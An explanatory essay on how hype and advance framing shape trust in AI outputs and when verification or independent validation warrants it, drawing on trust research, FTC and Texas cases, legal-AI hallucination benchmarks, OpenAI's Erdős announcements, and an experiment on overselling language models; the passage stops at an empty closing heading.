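# How hype shapes trust in AI outputs, and when verification justifies that trust

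## What trust, reliance, hype and verification mean

Trust in artificial intelligence means expecting an AI system to do a certain job while accepting the risk that it will not. Researchers study it because people who use AI outputs, such as a suggested diagnosis or a block of code, often cannot tell at a glance which ones are right. In the 1980s engineers were already worrying about when the operators of nuclear plants and other complex machinery should trust their automatic equipment. Operators turned out to trust it too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

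Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary of trust in AI. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers on the subject in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. They found that "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance" and "warranted trust" were all common terms, and that each often had more than one definition. The differences matter, and a small example shows most of them.

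A café owner has to sign a two-year coffee machine lease online. In January 2026, the electronic-signature company Docusign announced a feature that shows signers a plain-English AI summary of the key terms. According to the summary of her lease, the owner can cancel on thirty days' notice. She can rely on that summary and sign, or she can read all eleven pages of the lease first.

### Trust and reliance

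If the café owner signs the lease because of the summary, she relies on it. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an output or acting on it. Trust is the attitude behind it. Lee and See distinguish the two because many things can affect whether an attitude leads to action. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. The café owner may trust the summary and still read the lease because her accountant insists. She may also have little trust in the summary but sign anyway because the delivery slot closes at five.

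Some scholars define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which makes it more like an intention. Lee and See object that anyone who treats trust as an intention or a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do, and that a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust.

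Distrust differs from a lack of trust. Someone who distrusts AI summaries believes they may fail her and guards against it, while someone who has never thought about them just has no trust in them. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on a widely used twelve-item questionnaire. Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale running from one to the other. The distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, so the wording may explain some of that separation.

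### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) explains when the owner's trust would be well placed. It starts from the premise that trust exists only where a person sees that a bad outcome is possible but not certain. If the owner drafted the lease herself and knows it by heart, a wrong summary cannot hurt her, so reading it involves no trust. For the same reason, the paper argues, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

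Trust is always trust that the system will do a particular job. Jacovi and colleagues call this job the "contract", and it may be stated or merely understood. The owner might trust the tool to pick out the monthly payment in a lease but not to notice an odd clause about repairs. The job includes the setting, because a medical classifier, for example, can do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on rare ones.

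Docusign's documents show why it helps to state what an AI summary is being trusted to do. In announcing the summaries, Docusign promises faster review and more confidence, and cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which nearly 75% of signers said they would feel more confident with an AI summary. The announcement gives no figure for how often the summaries are right. Docusign's terms for its AI services give no warranty on the output, warn that it may be incorrect, and make the customer responsible for reviewing its accuracy. An owner who trusts the summary to be accurate is therefore trusting it for something Docusign does not guarantee.

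Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on being able to tell where it goes right and where it goes wrong. An average score alone does not show this. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its mistakes follow a pattern and the user knows the pattern, she can still trust it on the cases it handles well.

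A system is trustworthy, in their terms, if it is capable of doing the job, and a user's trust is *warranted* if that capability causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. The interface doesn't make the predictions any better, and this user would trust the model just as much if it got worse while the interface stayed the same. A good interface is still some evidence of quality, because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models.

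That suggests a test, which they set out as a procedure:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how good it really is, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

How much a user's trust changes when the tool changes indicates how much of that trust was warranted. For the lease, an experimenter could swap in a summariser that drops every second cancellation clause, keep the page looking the same, let people use it for a while, and ask again how much they trust it. The period of use matters because a user needs some way to learn of the change, such as her own checks, a published test or the opinion of an expert who has examined the tool. Otherwise, her trust cannot respond to it. Jacovi and colleagues themselves describe methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust as underdeveloped.

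### Right by luck

Lee and See use calibration, the older idea, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust, which later writers often call undertrust, is trust that falls short of them. The corresponding errors in behaviour are overreliance, which is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct ones.

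Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as another word for "warranted", and Benk and Sokol (2026) still conflate the two in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Yet on the causal definition, trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose a firm advertises that its tool's summaries are right 90% of the time, though nobody at the firm has tested this. The owner believes the advert, and by chance the figure is correct. Her trust is calibrated because the accuracy she expects matches the tool's actual accuracy, but it is not warranted, because she took her expectation from the advert and would have expected 90% however accurate the tool was.

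An update then makes the tool worse, and its accuracy falls to 70%. The advert stays up. Two other owners, who get their expectations in other ways, make the contrast plainer:

| How the owner forms her expectation | She expects, while the tool is 90% accurate | She expects, once it is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the advert | 90% | 90% |
| Reads a fresh independent test of each version | 90% | 70% |
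| Reads the same test and always takes off 20 points | 70% | 50% |

Before the update, comparing *c* with *a* could not distinguish the owner who believes the advert from the one who reads the tests. Afterwards, the owner who believes the advert expects ten bad summaries in a hundred and gets thirty. The habitual doubter's trust rises and falls with the tool's performance, so it passes the manipulation test, but it is always too low. Trust can therefore be warranted but badly calibrated, as the doubter's is, or calibrated without being warranted, as the advert believer's was before the update. Mehrotra and colleagues accept that appropriate trust need not be warranted, and give the example of a shopper who trusts a website because it is polished. They do expect warranted trust mostly to be appropriate.

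Lee and See have a further term, resolution, that comes close to what the manipulation test picks up. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor when large changes in the machine produce small changes in trust. The owner who believes the advert has none. Experience may give her some, since after enough missed penalty clauses she will stop believing the 90%, and from then on the tool's real performance has a hold on what she thinks of it. (Philosophers dispute whether a reliable source justifies belief when nobody can explain how it works, which is a separate question.)

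Benk and Sokol object that calibration assumes a known right answer. They imagine a hiker who, with a storm coming, asks an AI tool which of two paths is better. The tool correctly picks the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but there was no known right answer about which path the hiker should have taken, or whether to wait for the fog to lift. The objection seems right, and it limits where these terms apply. The café can check whether its lease contains a cancellation right by reading it. It has no similar way to check whether it should lease a coffee machine at all, so "90% accurate" may mean nothing for that decision.

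### Hype, and dismissal without evidence

The untested 90% figure is a clear example of hype. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype in science as exaggerating benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions unwarranted by "the evidence we have so far". For AI, hype therefore means promoting a system with claims that go beyond the evidence available at the time.

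Hype in this sense need not be a lie. One of Intemann's cases is a 2016 newspaper story about a stem-cell treatment for stroke, with a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could now walk. The trial had eighteen patients, six of whom had serious adverse effects, and its design could show only whether the treatment was safe, as the article noted. Even if nobody meant to deceive, a lay reader would think the evidence was far better than it was. Omission can have the same effect. News stories about athletes who had injections of platelet-rich plasma mostly made no claim of scientific proof, but they left out that trials had failed to find a benefit for many sports injuries.

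Docusign's survey found that people expect to feel more confident, and the announcement presents this as evidence about confidence. A signer could easily take it as evidence of accuracy. Whether the announcement amounts to hype depends on what the company's own tests show and how likely signers are to draw that inference.

Intemann argues that calling something hype always involves value judgements, because someone has to decide what the audience most needs and how much evidence is enough given how harmful a mistake would be. Enthusiasm that is acceptable in a grant proposal, which experts will read sceptically, may be reckless in a newspaper. Hype therefore comes in degrees, and reasonable people will disagree about cases. It also can't be detected just by counting how often an article mentions benefits and risks, as some studies have tried to do.

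Because the standard is the evidence at the time, a claim can turn out true and still have been hype. Suppose the firm makes up its 90% figure in January and a proper test in June finds 90%. The January claim was still hype, because the firm had no evidence for it then. The June result is a good reason to believe the figure from June onwards, but no reason to believe the firm's next figure. American advertising law has a similar rule. The Federal Trade Commission (1984), the US consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, and later proof that the claim was true does not absolve them, though the agency says that suing over a claim now known to be true is often not worth its time. By the same standard, a bold claim that rested on good evidence when someone made it was not hype, even if it later proves false.

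Exaggeration can also make something seem worse than it is, which Intemann calls alarmism. In 1995 American newswires reported that calcium channel blockers, a blood-pressure treatment, might raise patients' risk of a heart attack by 60%. The reports left out that the studies covered only short-acting versions at higher than normal doses, and that the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease. Some patients stopped taking their medication. A columnist who declares AI contract summaries worthless without having tested any is similarly alarmist. If the summaries are good but the café owner believes the column, she undertrusts them, and may sign a lease she has not understood because she ignored the only aid she had time to use. Her distrust is also unwarranted in the causal sense, since an improvement in the tool would not change the column.

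The two kinds of exaggeration do not always require the same amount of evidence. Intemann discusses a biologist who warned about the plastics chemical BPA, based on limited research in mice, when baby bottles contained it. She thinks the warning may have been reasonable because the possible harm was so serious. By that reasoning, advice to check a cancellation clause yourself needs very little evidence because following it takes five minutes, while advice never to use these tools needs much more.

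Hype can also produce undertrust, even when nobody believes it. Intemann points out that people who notice exaggeration have good reason to distrust whoever is exaggerating. If a firm has repeatedly exaggerated its test results, nobody may believe the first honest ones it reports.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking a particular output against a standard independent of the system's outputs. The owner can do this by finding the cancellation clause in the lease and reading it. Docusign's feature also lets signers type in questions, such as what happens if they need to cancel, but a second answer from the same system, however clear, is not verification unless it leads her to the clause and she reads it.

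Validation measures how often a system is right on cases like those people will use it for. A firm might run its summariser on 500 leases that lawyers have already annotated and find it right on 450. Jacovi and colleagues list the assumptions behind such a result: the lawyers' annotations are correct, the 500 leases are representative, conditions have not changed much since the test, and the scoring matches the job. The scoring is easy to get wrong. If the testers marked only the terms that appeared in each summary, a tool that left out every penalty clause could score very well.

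Validation is one of the main ways trust in a system can become warranted, but the owner cannot tell from a sound figure of 90% whether her summary is one of the bad ones. She can find out through verification, at least for the clause she looks up, and she then no longer has to trust the tool on that point. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, reports that philosophers commonly reserve trust for situations in which one cannot monitor the other party, which fits this case. After reading the clause, the owner knows whether she can cancel on thirty days' notice, but she doesn't know how good the next summary will be or whether this one left out something in the other ten pages.

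## How claims about AI come to exceed their evidence

The invented 90% in the café owner's advert is the simplest kind of hype. Most of the cases that researchers and regulators have documented begin with something real, such as a test result or a useful discovery, which someone then exaggerates.

### A detector for academic writing

Workado sold a tool called AI Content Detector, which judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised it as 98% accurate, and the Federal Register (2025) records that the claim covered "all types of text" from programs like ChatGPT. The company also said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the model had been trained only for academic writing. In independent testing on general-purpose text, the detector was right 53% of the time, little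 better than a coin toss, so an editor who used it to check freelance articles would have learned almost nothing.

The tool may well have been good at checking academic writing, but Workado was selling it to people who wanted to check blog posts. A score on academic papers is no evidence of how well the tool works on those.

American law treats unsupported claims about AI as an advertising problem. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for what they claim. The amount of evidence they need depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would accept. An advertiser that says tests prove something must have those tests. If Workado had advertised a figure for academic papers only, it would have needed evidence only about academic papers.

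The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. It is still unsettled what evidence an AI product needs to meet that standard. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to include information about how the company trained and tested the model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

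### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals AI software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it claimed that its products produced critical hallucinations less than 0.001% of the time and severe ones less than once in 100,000. (These are the same number written in two ways.)

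A hospital can't do much with a figure for severe hallucinations unless it knows what counts as severe. If the software leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the omission could count as a severe hallucination, or as no hallucination at all, because the software wrote nothing false.

To claim with the usual 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would also need qualified people to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would have to read more. The number is this large because, if the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe errors in *n* summaries would be (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which does not fall below 5% until *n* is about 300,000.

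The Texas attorney general alleged that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reported, said it believed its error rate was accurate. The two sides settled in September 2024 without payment, so the case never established the real rate. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that at least four Texas hospitals had the software, and that the state imposed stricter requirements on the company's future marketing without a new AI law.

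### What "hallucination-free" meant

Legal research companies went further than Pieces and more or less promised no hallucinations. Courts had already sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs with invented cases, so the promise was appealing. The companies based it on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model to use in writing its answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns its rival Westlaw, said in February 2024 that the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

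In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested those promises, which the companies had published without empirical evidence. They first had to define "hallucination", because the companies used the word in different ways. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases or statutes. Another defined hallucinations as answers that sound plausible but are completely false.

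LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations was narrower than it looked. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It cited a real case, but another judge had written the opinion. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that it led to a real document. The researchers point out that, by that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be hallucination-free.

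They therefore counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and properly cited. They classified refusals, and correct answers without citations for their main claims, as incomplete.

The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had recently changed. Another 22 contained a false assumption, to test whether the tool would accept it, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team registered the questions publicly before running them (with one exception), so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only those the tools got wrong. People with legal expertise then graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, graded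 a sample of 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the team tested without access to a legal database. So retrieval helped, but not as much as the companies had claimed.

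The equal 17% hallucination rates for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI are misleading on their own. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions, and nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Answer length also affects the rates, because a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw had more chances to fail.

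Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided while citing the right case. A lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would have missed the error.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and they say plainly that their rates are not estimates of how often these tools go wrong in ordinary use. The claim that "Legal AI is wrong a third of the time" is therefore overstated in the same way as Workado's, because it treats a score on one set of questions as a general fact about the tools.

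### The companies' own figures

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's main AI tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes. That is a fair complaint about the incomplete answers, which made up 62% of the product's responses. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which it said was the right one for the job. LawSites (2024) reported that this tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

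Thomson Reuters replied that its internal testing showed accuracy of approximately 90% "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) describes the method. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. That is a serious procedure, and the company's 90% and Stanford's 42% could both be honest results. Customers may ask easier questions than the Stanford team did, and the company's graders may have passed answers that the team would have called incomplete. Incomplete answers can't explain the whole gap, though, because only 67% of Westlaw's answers in the Stanford test were free of hallucinations.

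Customers have to take the company's word for the 90% figure, because the company used its own questions, grading standard and graders. Even if the figure were exactly right, it would not support the earlier marketing. At 90% accuracy, one answer in ten is wrong or deficient in some way, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" hallucinations unless most of those failures were not hallucinations.

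LexisNexis also said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. It defended its slogan by explaining that "linked" meant the user could click through and review the source, and pointed out that it had released an improved version of the product in late April, just after the Stanford team finished testing the old one. Yet an article on the LexisNexis website announced that Stanford had found Lexis+ AI accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. That ratio was correct for the product in the comparison, Ask Practical Law AI.

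### Choosing which results to show

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single impressive answer is weak evidence of how well it usually answers. Someone who saw only the best of ten attempts would think the model much better than it is. Careful testers therefore ask each question several times. *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research tools by the American evaluation company Vals AI, put each of its 200 questions to each product at least three times.

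The same selection can happen among products. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published report covers three smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, but not Westlaw or LexisNexis, so it can't show whether those two had improved since the Stanford study.

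The specialist tools were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80%. Lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored lower, although Vals thinks their shorter answers may have lowered their scores. Anyone still citing the 2024 error rates as evidence against all legal AI in late 2025 was probably underestimating it.

The press release *Vals Legal AI Report Establishes Alexi as a Leading Legal AI Platform*, carried by AM 920 The Answer, shows how marketing can select favorable results from such a table. It reports that Alexi scored 80% for accuracy against 71% for the lawyers, and tied for the highest score on questions about a single jurisdiction. Those results are real, but Counsel Stack scored highest on all three of the report's criteria, and ChatGPT was as accurate as Alexi. The market leaders were also absent from the comparison, which weakens the claim that Alexi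 is a "leading" platform.

A later study tested Westlaw and LexisNexis on a different task. Both companies sell AI surveys of the law in all fifty American states, which LexisNexis calls "groundbreaking". *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, using a compilation by government lawyers as the answer key. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions listed in the key, a serious fault in a product meant to find them all.

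The best performer in this test, at 83%, was STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers running the test had built. When they checked its apparent mistakes, they found that many were omissions by the government lawyers, and correcting for these raised its accuracy to 92%. They did not have the resources to correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the 92% is not comparable with the 58% and 64%. Westlaw was at a further disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut background that the other tools received.

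These studies cannot be combined to show a trend, since each used different questions and mostly different products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, calls each one a snapshot and notes that, in one test of citation checking, newer models did not always hallucinate less than older ones.

### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Some claims come to exceed their evidence as people repeat them, with no test involved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician. Bloom labels some of them "open", which, as The Decoder explained, means that he personally does not know of a solution.

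In October 2025, people at OpenAI began posting about using the company's GPT-5 model on the list. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The first post was modest. Then the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then claimed that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

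Changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" alters only a couple of words, and someone who did not know how Bloom used "open" in his list could do it in good faith. GPT-5 had also done something useful by finding solutions to ten of the problems that Bloom had missed. But this was evidence of skill at searching the literature, and Weil presented it as evidence of skill at proving theorems. Messaging Bloom before posting would have cleared up the mistake.

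OpenAI made a bigger claim seven months later, on 20 May 2026, when it announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős's about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős thought the maximum number of pairs would be *n* raised to a power that falls towards 1 as *n* increases, so it would grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The new arrangements of points keep that power at least a fixed amount above 1, however large *n* gets. Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* puts that amount at 0.014 and reports that nine mathematicians verified the result.

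This time, mathematicians given early access checked the result before OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI published their remarks alongside the announcement. Bloom was among those who supported the result. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reported that Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". The May claim was far bolder than the October one, but it was not hype, because the evidence for it already existed when OpenAI made it.

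The earlier episode still counted against the company in later coverage. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), a news report, added "for real this time" to its headline and retold the story of Weil's post before discussing the proof.

### Forecasts that were too low

Despite these cases, it would have been a mistake to discount AI companies' predictions about the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

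Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a great unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. According to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, they reached that level in April.

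"Almost everyone" is a little strong. The research group Epoch AI looked at forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%, but they underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Todd's own list also includes forecasts that held up, such as that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP. Most of the big misses concern benchmark scores, which can lose their meaning as a test ages, as has happened with some coding benchmarks.

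Todd scores how predictions turned out, not the evidence behind them, so a company leader who was roughly right may still have had little evidence at the time. But the same test applies to people who dismissed the predictions. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw that progress.

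Fast progress in general is also weak evidence about any one product. Afane and colleagues published their 58% figure for Westlaw's survey tool in March 2026, while models' scores on FrontierMath were rising quickly.

### Letting outsiders check

Magesh and colleagues could test Westlaw's main tool only after Thomson Reuters reversed its refusal to give them access, and Vals needs each vendor's consent to test its product. Outsiders face the same problem with the developers of the most powerful models, because much of the evidence about safety is inside those companies.

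In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, along with company laptops and office space. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

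So far only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish. A reader who sees a favourable review from an evaluator that needs such approval cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. The vendor that withdrew from the Vals test raises the same problem.

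OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

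Critics doubt that access of this kind is enough. Experts told Reuters that the companies still choose who reviews them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell seems right about coverage, but six people who can read internal incident reports may still catch a misleading safety claim that no outsider could have tested.

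These evaluators examine the developers' models and safety practices, but not the legal and medical products that other companies build on those models. A hospital that wants to know how often its note-writing software is wrong must rely on the vendor's figure, find an independent test or run its own.

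## How a description given before use changes trust

An editor who bought Workado's detector had read a claim of 98% accuracy before she used it. Researchers call such advance descriptions "framing". Framing could lead to overreliance in three stages: the claim raises a person's expectations, those expectations influence her opinion of the system even after she has used it, and her good opinion leads her to accept a wrong answer. Many experiments have found that claims raise expectations, but very few have checked whether people then accept more wrong answers.

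### The same model with different introductions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six language models. Three were OpenAI's GPT models and three were Anthropic's Claude models, with each trio ranked bottom, middle and top by public benchmarks. Participants first saw a landing page with a model's name, its release year and its scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they would use. The "oversold" third got a weaker model than the page described, so they might read about GPT-5 and then unknowingly work with GPT-3.5. The "undersold" third got a stronger one.

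Participants rated the model before using it:

| Group | Expected usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate description | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Between the oversold and undersold groups, *d* was 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. With a *d* of 0.66, a random person from the oversold group would give a higher rating than a random person from the undersold group about 68% of the time.

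Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from underselling. People who read an accurate description rated the model almost as highly as the oversold group did, while the undersold group rated it well below both. Perhaps people already expect so much of any chatbot that a glowing description does little to raise their ratings.

The paper is inconsistent about when participants gave these ratings. Its procedure section says they completed the questionnaires before seeing the landing page, which would mean the page could not have caused the gap, but elsewhere the paper treats the gap as the page's effect. The procedure section is probably mistaken, because random assignment alone would produce a gap this large in the intelligence ratings only about once in a thousand experiments.

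The participants then did three tasks with the model, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task won $10.

The groups' ratings moved closer together after people used the model. The oversold group lowered its ratings, the undersold group raised them, and the group given an accurate description lowered them slightly. The further the description was from the truth, the more the ratings moved. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed without closing, but they don't statistically test the remaining gap, so it is hard to say how much of the first impression lasted. If the oversold group did still give higher ratings, that is striking, because it had used weaker models on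 average.

Two things predicted how a participant's opinion of the model changed: whether it had met their expectations, and how much confidence they had gained in working with it. The quality of their work did not predict the change. The result for expectations is a little circular, since someone who says a model fell short of expectations will naturally rate it lower than before. The result for confidence is more informative because those questions were about the participant's own ability.

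### Prompting and the quality of the work

The groups also worked differently, most clearly on the funny phrases. Oversold participants sent more messages, and their messages were shorter and closer together. They tended to give orders, such as "Something funnier", while undersold participants more often built on one of the model's ideas. The oversold group's final phrases were about twice as close to the model's wording.

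That last result is the study's closest measure of reliance, but the landing page may not be the cause. Two-thirds of the oversold group had a bottom-tier model, and two-thirds of the undersold group had a top-tier one. Someone who keeps getting dull phrases may well demand funnier ones, whatever they read beforehand. The comparisons between groups do not separate the effect of the description from that of the model.

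The researchers did separate the effects of model and description on the quality of the finished work. They had GPT-5 score each submission, then estimated both effects together. Moving up one tier of model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Moving up one step in description, for example from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.276). That *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so the description could have lowered the score slightly or raised it a fair amount. The scoring was also noisy, since GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' at only 0.30, although the human raters agreed no better with one another.

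People may be more careful with a medical question than with a joke, where a bad answer does little harm. The models are also old. The newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The researchers did not correct their *p*-values for the number of tests they ran. After a standard correction for the six comparisons between groups' first impressions, the difference between the oversold and undersold groups would remain significant for intelligence but not for usefulness. Above all, the tasks never required anyone to decide whether to accept a wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show whether overselling leads to overreliance.

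### What this means for leaderboards

Some public rankings of AI models depend on users' preferences. If a model's fame makes people judge it more favorably, it will rank higher, and the higher rank will add to its fame. The experiment included part of this loop because its landing pages showed reasoning and creativity scores taken from the rankings of LMArena, a site where people compare models. Morabito and colleagues argue that preference data may measure "expectation management at least as much as model capability".

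The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Each participant used a single model and believed they knew which one it was. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of this kind, voters compare answers from two unnamed models and learn the names only after voting. This should remove much of the effect of reputation, unless voters can recognise a model from its style. The researchers say it is an open question how much hiding the names achieves.

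Their warning applies more directly where people know what they are rating, as in an app's star ratings or a staff survey after a software trial. A company choosing between two assistants could hide the assistants' names from the staff who test them. It could also ask the staff beforehand what they expect, and account for those expectations when comparing the ratings.

### Expectations with no AI behind them

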